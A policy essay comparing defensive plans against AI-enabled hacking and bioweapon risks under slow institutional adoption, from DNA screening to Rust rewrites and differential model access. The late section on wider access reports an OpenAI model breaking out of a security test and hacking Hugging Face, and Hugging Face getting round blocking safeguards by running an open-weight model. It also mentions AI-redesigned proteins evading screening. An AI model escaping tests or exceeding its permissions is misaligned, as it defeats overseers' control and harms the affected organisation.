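Improvements are easier to spread when there are few suppliers. In 2023 Microsoft researchers discovered that some AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past screening software. They worked privately with suppliers and software makers on an update before publishing the finding in 2025. The updated software still missed some sequences, but it reached much of the industry without hospitals or building owners having to act.

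Governments have been slower than the suppliers. In 2024 the White House issued rules requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 a new administration told officials to revise or replace those rules within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. RAND's roadmap of August 2026 still recommends disrupting attackers' access to the materials they need, according to Axios. Compulsory screening would require far fewer organisations to change than installing filters in six million buildings would, so most of the remaining delay is in making and enforcing the rules.

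## Which defensive acceleration plans fail if absorption is slow?

Screening DNA orders is easier than fitting filters in six million buildings, largely because far fewer organisations have to do it. To help judge other defensive plans, we can ask how many organisations have to change what they do, whether they can do it within the head start, and whether the plan still helps if only some of them manage it.

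The number of organisations matters most when all of them must act. Suppose each has a 90% chance of acting in time, independently of the others. A plan that needs five organisations to act has a 59% chance of working, and one that needs 50 has about a 0.5% chance. If each organisation instead protects only its own customers, either plan delivers 90% of its intended protection on average.

Estimates of the head start in hacking range from a few months to about a year. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, write that open-weight models have tended to trail the frontier by about eight months. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, put the gap at a few months at most. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, most assessments suggest that China will match the newest American models in just under a year, if it has not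 already.

The verdicts below assume an eight-month head start and slow absorption by all but the most capable organisations. A plan survives if most of its benefit could arrive within the head start. It is weakened if it would help only some defenders by then, or would help mainly afterwards. It fails if most of the people it is meant to protect would still be exposed at the end of it.

| Plan | Who has to change | Can they do it in eight months? | Does partial adoption help? | Verdict |
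|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential access | A few big suppliers, or thousands of operators | Suppliers can, most operators can't | Yes | Weakened |
| Mass flaw-finding in other people's code | Hundreds of projects, then their users | Mostly not | Yes, but publishing fixes can hurt slow users | Fails |
| AI security tools that weak organisations run themselves | Every such organisation | Mostly not | Yes, for those that adopt | Fails |
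| Free, open defensive tools | Every user, unless a supplier builds the tool in | Capable users can | Yes | Weakened |
| Rewriting code in safer languages or proving it correct | Maintainers, software makers and users | No | Yes, one library at a time | Weakened |
| Protections that suppliers switch on | A few suppliers | Yes, for products they can update | Yes | Survives |
| Screening of DNA orders | A limited number of suppliers | Probably | Somewhat, but refused customers can go elsewhere | Survives |
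| Emergency AI teams for government | A few agencies | Only with preparation | Yes | Weakened |

### Giving defenders better access

Ee and Kraprayoon coined the term "differential access" in 2025. Under the scheme they helped to develop, an AI company first tests how well its model can hack. It then ranks defenders by how much harm would follow if they failed, and by how safely and quickly they could use the model. Depending on the results, it takes one of three approaches:

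- Promote access, for lower-risk models. The company lets nearly everyone use the model, may publish its parameters, and offers discounts or technical help to the defenders it most wants to reach.
- Manage access, for riskier models. A maker of operating systems might get the model with few restrictions. A vetted security researcher could use it to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real, but not to plan an attack on a particular target. Everyone else would get a version with stronger safeguards.
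- Deny by default, for the most dangerous models. Only a handful of defenders use the model directly. The company or a government can still run it for others, for instance by simulating an attack by a foreign state and telling the organisation how it got in.

Large software suppliers can make good use of any of these, because they own the code and can send fixes to their customers. Power and water companies are harder to help. The scheme gives them high priority because so many people depend on them, but it also recommends giving advanced access only to organisations that meet basic security standards and can absorb the tool. A water company that still uses default passwords would probably not qualify.

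Under the proposed solution, AI companies would give early access to firms that make industrial equipment, install it or monitor networks for several operators at once, rather than to the operators themselves. Governments would provide realistic test sites and relax some rules during trials. The first tools would list an operator's machines and flag unusual traffic, partly because this can reveal careless settings as well as software flaws. Careless settings were the main problem in all five infrastructure attacks that the proposal cites, including those on Colonial Pipeline and Ukraine's power grid. Five chosen cases can't show how common this is, but an operator can often correct a bad setting without waiting for a patch from the manufacturer.

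By June 2026, two months after Project Glasswing began, Ee and Kraprayoon thought that AI companies were managing access without doing enough to promote it. They call for a programme like Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up Covid vaccines. The new programme would choose which defenders to help first, turn models into tools that suit them, and send engineers to install the tools. They point to a federal programme that is spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals. One team in that programme is building digital copies of hospital networks so that nobody has to test patches on a working scanner.

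Sending engineers would address the right problem, but America has about 150,000 public water systems. If each got just one week of an engineer's time, covering them all within eight months would take about 4,300 engineers. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want to start with the companies that serve the most customers and the operators whose failure would do the most damage.

Slow absorption weakens differential access, because early access reaches strong suppliers in time but reaches most weak operators only through intermediaries. A trial could change that verdict. The plan would survive if ordinary water companies with early access and visiting engineers fixed their serious weaknesses within eight months, and similar companies without that help did not. It would fail if suppliers with early access protected their customers no sooner than other suppliers did.

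### Finding flaws in other people's code

By November 2026, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Sending a fix with each report seems to help. The security company Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs that an AI-assisted project reported in 70 open-source codebases. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of them, or 23%, and another 213 fixes were waiting for approval. The comparison is rough because the two efforts covered different software and used different methods to count reports. Two thirds of the project's reports still had no fix accepted or waiting.

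Searching may also become too expensive for defenders. Traditional security software costs almost nothing to run on one more machine, but Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, points out that the best AI models need a lot of computing power for every run. Suppose a thorough search costs $10,000 per system. A hospital group would have to spend $5 million to search all 500 of its systems, while an attacker could search five of them for $50,000. Withers reports that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate the search would cost about a fifth as much after eight months, but by then attackers would have the same model.

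Publishing a security flaw can do more harm than good for users who are slow to install the fix. In *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an article from the investment firm a16z, Ezra and Zhang (2026) report that after two critical flaws in PHP leaked in October, attempts to exploit them reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix came out. Amazon's security chief wrote that AI makes it easier to turn a patch into a working exploit.

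Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each month of discovering a secret flaw on their own, but can build a working exploit within three days of a patch being published. A hospital that takes 60 days to install the patch is exposed for 57 days. If the maintainers had kept the flaw secret, the hospital's expected exposure over the first year would have been about 21 days. Publication is still better for everyone who patches within three days. It is also better for the slow hospital if AI raises the attackers' chance of discovery to 5% a month, because its expected exposure under secrecy would then be about 90 days. The argument for secrecy therefore gets weaker as attackers get better at finding flaws. Maintainers of open-source software also can't fix a flaw without showing the change to everyone.

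Mass flaw-finding fails to protect the public during the head start, although it works well for companies like Mozilla that search their own code and update their users' software automatically. This conclusion would be wrong if maintainers fixed flaws faster than new reports arrived for several months in a row, and users installed the fixes promptly.

Flaw-finding could be much more valuable if a stronger model finds every flaw that a weaker one would, a question Withers raises. Defenders who search with the best model and fix what it finds would then leave nothing for attackers with last year's model to exploit. But if each model finds some flaws that the others miss, as human researchers do, attackers would still have flaws to exploit after defenders had fixed everything the best model found.

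### Tools for organisations without security staff

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that AI could help overstretched security teams detect threats, repair flaws and respond to attacks. This is plausible, but the organisations in most trouble may not have a security team. Murphy and Stone write that trailing-edge organisations often don't provide enough money or staff to follow existing good practice, let alone to keep up with what better AI makes possible.

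CSIS finds that the strongest results for AI-enabled defence still come from pilots or controlled tests, which are easier settings than wide use across infrastructure. In October 2026, security experts interviewed for *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) said the industry had adapted very unevenly. In a 2024 US government pilot, analysts sometimes needed a lot of time to learn an AI tool that was barely better than what they had. Today's tools are far more capable and probably easier to use, so the benefit should be larger, but people still have to supervise them.

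Supervision matters because attackers can turn a defensive tool against its owner. Withers compares this to an autoimmune disease. If a system automatically cuts off any account that behaves suspiciously, an intruder may be able to make it lock out a hospital's administrators. A bank would have staff who could take back control, but a small clinic might have to wait for its supplier to do it.

AI tools therefore fail as a plan for trailing-edge organisations if each one has to choose, install and run them. They work better if a managed security provider runs the tool for hundreds of clinics, because only the provider needs the expertise. The provider still needs each clinic's permission to change its machines and someone to call when a change goes wrong. Having each clinic run its own tool would look like a better plan if clinics with no security specialist could set one up by themselves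 within a few months and then patch measurably faster than similar clinics without it.

Making the tools free helps with only part of this. CSIS recommends that a coalition of companies publish some defensive tools as open source and give small businesses and local utilities money and technical help. Free tools have worked before. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of fuzzers, programs that find flaws by automatically trying huge numbers of inputs. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download one, including attackers, yet fuzzers became a core part of defence, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they want to test.

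Most people benefit from fuzzers without running one, because the makers of their software did. A free tool for securing a reservoir's pumps would need a user at each reservoir, or a manufacturer willing to build it into the pumps. Slow absorption therefore weakens open tools, but they can survive if a few intermediaries adopt them, as web hosts did with Let's Encrypt. Funders could encourage adoption by paying part of a grant when the tool works and the rest if small organisations are still using it a year later. This verdict would be too pessimistic if small organisations took up free tools about as quickly as large ones, and too generous if hardly anyone outside large technology companies used them after a few years.

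### Replacing dangerous code

Many flaws come from programs that read or write parts of memory they should not touch. The older programming languages C and C++ make these mistakes easy, and memory errors account for an estimated 70% of vulnerabilities in code written in them. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most memory errors by checking how a program uses memory before it runs.

*The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the American think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), would use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030. The budget is about $100 million over five years, or about a dollar a line. A new non-profit would choose widely used libraries that have few maintainers and good automated tests. AI would write the translation, software would check that the old and new versions behave alike, and experts would review the result. Staff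 would then help maintainers and Linux distributors to switch.

Each rewrite removes a whole class of flaws, including many that nobody has found yet. In the earlier backlog example, a team received 100 flaws a month and could fix 40. If 70 of those 100 were memory errors in code that had since been rewritten, only 30 would arrive and the backlog would shrink. Memory errors fell from 76% to 24% of vulnerabilities in Google's Android over six years, so a change on this scale is possible.

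IFP expects the project to save about $2 billion. Under its assumptions, removing one memory flaw saves $3,000 in repairs and an average of $24,000 in losses from attacks, because each flaw has a 0.5% chance of causing a $4.8 million incident. About nine tenths of the saving therefore depends on users installing the new library. If maintainers switched but users never updated, the project would save only about $220 million, which would still be more than it cost.

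The proposal acknowledges that many organisations run outdated software, and that maintainers who don't know Rust may be reluctant to take on a library written in it. A volunteer who has maintained a C library for 20 years could find that AI has replaced it with a Rust version she can't easily check. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes a tool, part of a US defence research programme, that relies on AI for the main step of translation because no universal rule-based translator exists. In 2025, IFP already thought that human review was taking more time than translation.

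Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, for instance that no user can read another user's files. According to Withers, it has mostly been confined to fields such as aircraft software and encryption because it is expensive and takes expertise. AI can take over much of the proving, but people still have to state exactly what the program should do, and a proof of the wrong property gives little protection.

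Slow absorption weakens the plan to make code safer, because little of the new code would be in use after eight months. But safer code also reduces how much everyone needs to absorb later, so a government that expects institutions to stay slow has more reason to start now. The plan would still work if maintainers accepted AI translations of several major libraries and distributors shipped them within months. It would fail if most of the new libraries were still unused two years after completion, or if they had as many serious flaws as the old ones.

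### Protection from a few suppliers

When a supplier controls a product, automatic updates require little from its users. Suppliers can also ship products with the safe settings on. A pump controller that won't work until someone changes its default password would protect a water company even if its staff had never read a security warning.

Many suppliers have been slow to do this. In 2007 the non-profit MITRE listed 13 "unforgivable" vulnerabilities, well-known mistakes that any competent test should catch. Withers notes that most of them are still among the most stubborn weaknesses in software. He wants government to insist on better products when it buys software and to hold companies more accountable for failures. This would require action from officials, but from far fewer of them than there are hospitals.

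Even when absorption is slow, suppliers can protect products that they can change remotely, but protections that require new equipment spread only as fast as owners replace the old. If industrial controllers last about 12 years and owners replace them at an even rate, a safer model will make up only about 6% of those in use after eight months.

Relying on a few suppliers also makes each of them a better target. In the SolarWinds attack, hackers put malicious code into a routine software update that went to about 18,000 organisations. The conclusion would change if such attacks, or faulty updates like CrowdStrike's, became so frequent that customers turned off automatic updates.

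DNA screening can also succeed if absorption is slow, because only a few suppliers have to act. Test orders would show whether it does. If a buyer refused by one company could easily get the same sequence from another, screening would be failing no matter how many companies took part.

### Emergency teams for government

Vaintrob proposes emergency teams of AI experts who could join the government at short notice. This plan involves only a few agencies, and even one working team would help, for example by advising officials on whether a new model is as dangerous as its developer believes.

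Such advice could have helped the White House in June 2026. As Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) recount in *The Next Mythos Moments*, it set up a voluntary process for developers to share new models before release. Less than two weeks later, it banned access to Anthropic's Mythos worldwide and stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think that officials with little expertise to draw on will tend either to crack down or to do nothing.

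A team can help officials make better decisions, but it can't patch thousands of hospitals. It also needs contracts, security clearances and contacts inside each agency before the emergency. Slow absorption therefore weakens the plan. An exercise would test this cheaply by sending a team to an agency it had never worked with. The plan would look much stronger if the team had a useful defence running within a week or two. It would fail if the team spent that time waiting for access to the computers.

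### More access, more time or stronger institutions?

People who agree that defenders need help disagree about what to do first. Some want to give the best models to as many defenders as possible, others want to restrict or delay release, and still others want to start with the institutions that have to respond.

The best recent example in favour of wider access comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the think tank CEPA, recounts that an OpenAI model broke out of a security test and hacked the company. Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work. It succeeded with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model run on its own computers. Williamson argues that sophisticated attackers will get capable models regardless of the rules, so restrictions mainly hold back defenders.

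Kapoor and Narayanan add that restrictions tend to grow. To keep a capability out of circulation, a government would eventually have to control open-weight models, ordinary paid access and perhaps even where researchers can work. They think one discovery that made models much cheaper to train could still defeat the effort.

Safeguards clearly can hurt a capable defender, and AI companies should have a quick way to lift them for one that is under attack. But Hugging Face is an AI company with the staff and computers to run its own model within days, which a county hospital doesn't have. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that attackers don't have to go through slow organisational adoption, so if everyone gets a model on the same day, attackers may be able to use it first.

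Supporters of delay can point out that releasing a model too late is easier to correct than releasing it too early. A company can still release a model it has held back too long, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, and attackers can strip out its safeguards. A phased release also lets the owners of important software search their own code for flaws before the model is widely available. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that defenders may have needed only a few weeks' lead in the case of Mythos.

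That may be true of Mozilla, but it is unlikely to be true of less capable software developers, let alone of organisations that have to install other people's patches. CSIS supports the 30-day review of new frontier models that the White House called for in June, but Verizon found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fix a known, actively exploited flaw on every affected machine. The review is meant for testing models, so it hasn't failed if it is too short for patching, but nobody should count on it to provide enough time to patch.

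Who can use a model during a delay matters as much as how long the delay lasts. If an AI company keeps the model from everyone, defenders get a warning but no new tool. They can still use the time to list their machines, change passwords and practise working without their computers. If the company gives the model to some defenders, those defenders get a head start and everyone else depends on them.

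The argument for building institutions first is strongest in biology. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that software companies could start patching as soon as they had Mythos, whereas vaccines, stockpiles and disease monitoring take much longer to prepare. If work on these begins only when a dangerous model appears, even a long delay in releasing it may not leave enough time. They recommend hiring technical experts into government now, preparing tests for open-weight models, and setting up DNA screening and stocks of protective equipment. Kapoor and Narayanan argue more broadly that better defences work against threats from any source, including those unrelated to AI.

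But institutions are slow to improve, which is how the problem arose. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at the patient work they recommend, because that work requires so many people to agree and cooperate. A president can restrict a model with one order, so restriction will often look more attractive even when it achieves less.

### Why extra time is worth more to those who can use it

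Delay and absorption are often complements, so more of one makes the other more valuable. Suppose a government extends the head start from three months to six. On the exponential curve used earlier, the extra time protects another 8% of organisations if the half-life of adoption is 24 months, 13% if it is 12 months, and 21% if it is six months. Extra time does not help organisations that will never adopt.

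The pattern reverses when absorption is already fast. With a half-life of one month, the same extension protects only another 11% of organisations, because nearly all of them have adopted within the first three months. On this curve, extra time and faster absorption stop being complements once fewer than about 37% of organisations are still exposed. Strong software companies may therefore be right that they don't need a long delay, while hospitals need both more time and more help using it.

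Ee and Kraprayoon use China's experience with Covid as an example of delay without absorption. After its first lockdowns, China largely kept the virus out for two years, but its vaccines were less potent than the Western mRNA vaccines and too few elderly people took them. When the government ended its zero-Covid policy, a large wave of deaths followed.

A government that restricts a model should therefore decide at the start what defenders should finish before the restriction ends. It might aim for every major equipment maker to have searched its products and every large water company to have listed its machines. It should also count the organisations still exposed each month. If that number falls no faster during the restriction than before it, the delay is not helping defenders prepare, and the government should change the help it offers before extending the delay. If the number falls just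 as fast in a country that released the model to everyone, and attacks there do not rise, those who want wider access will have the better argument.
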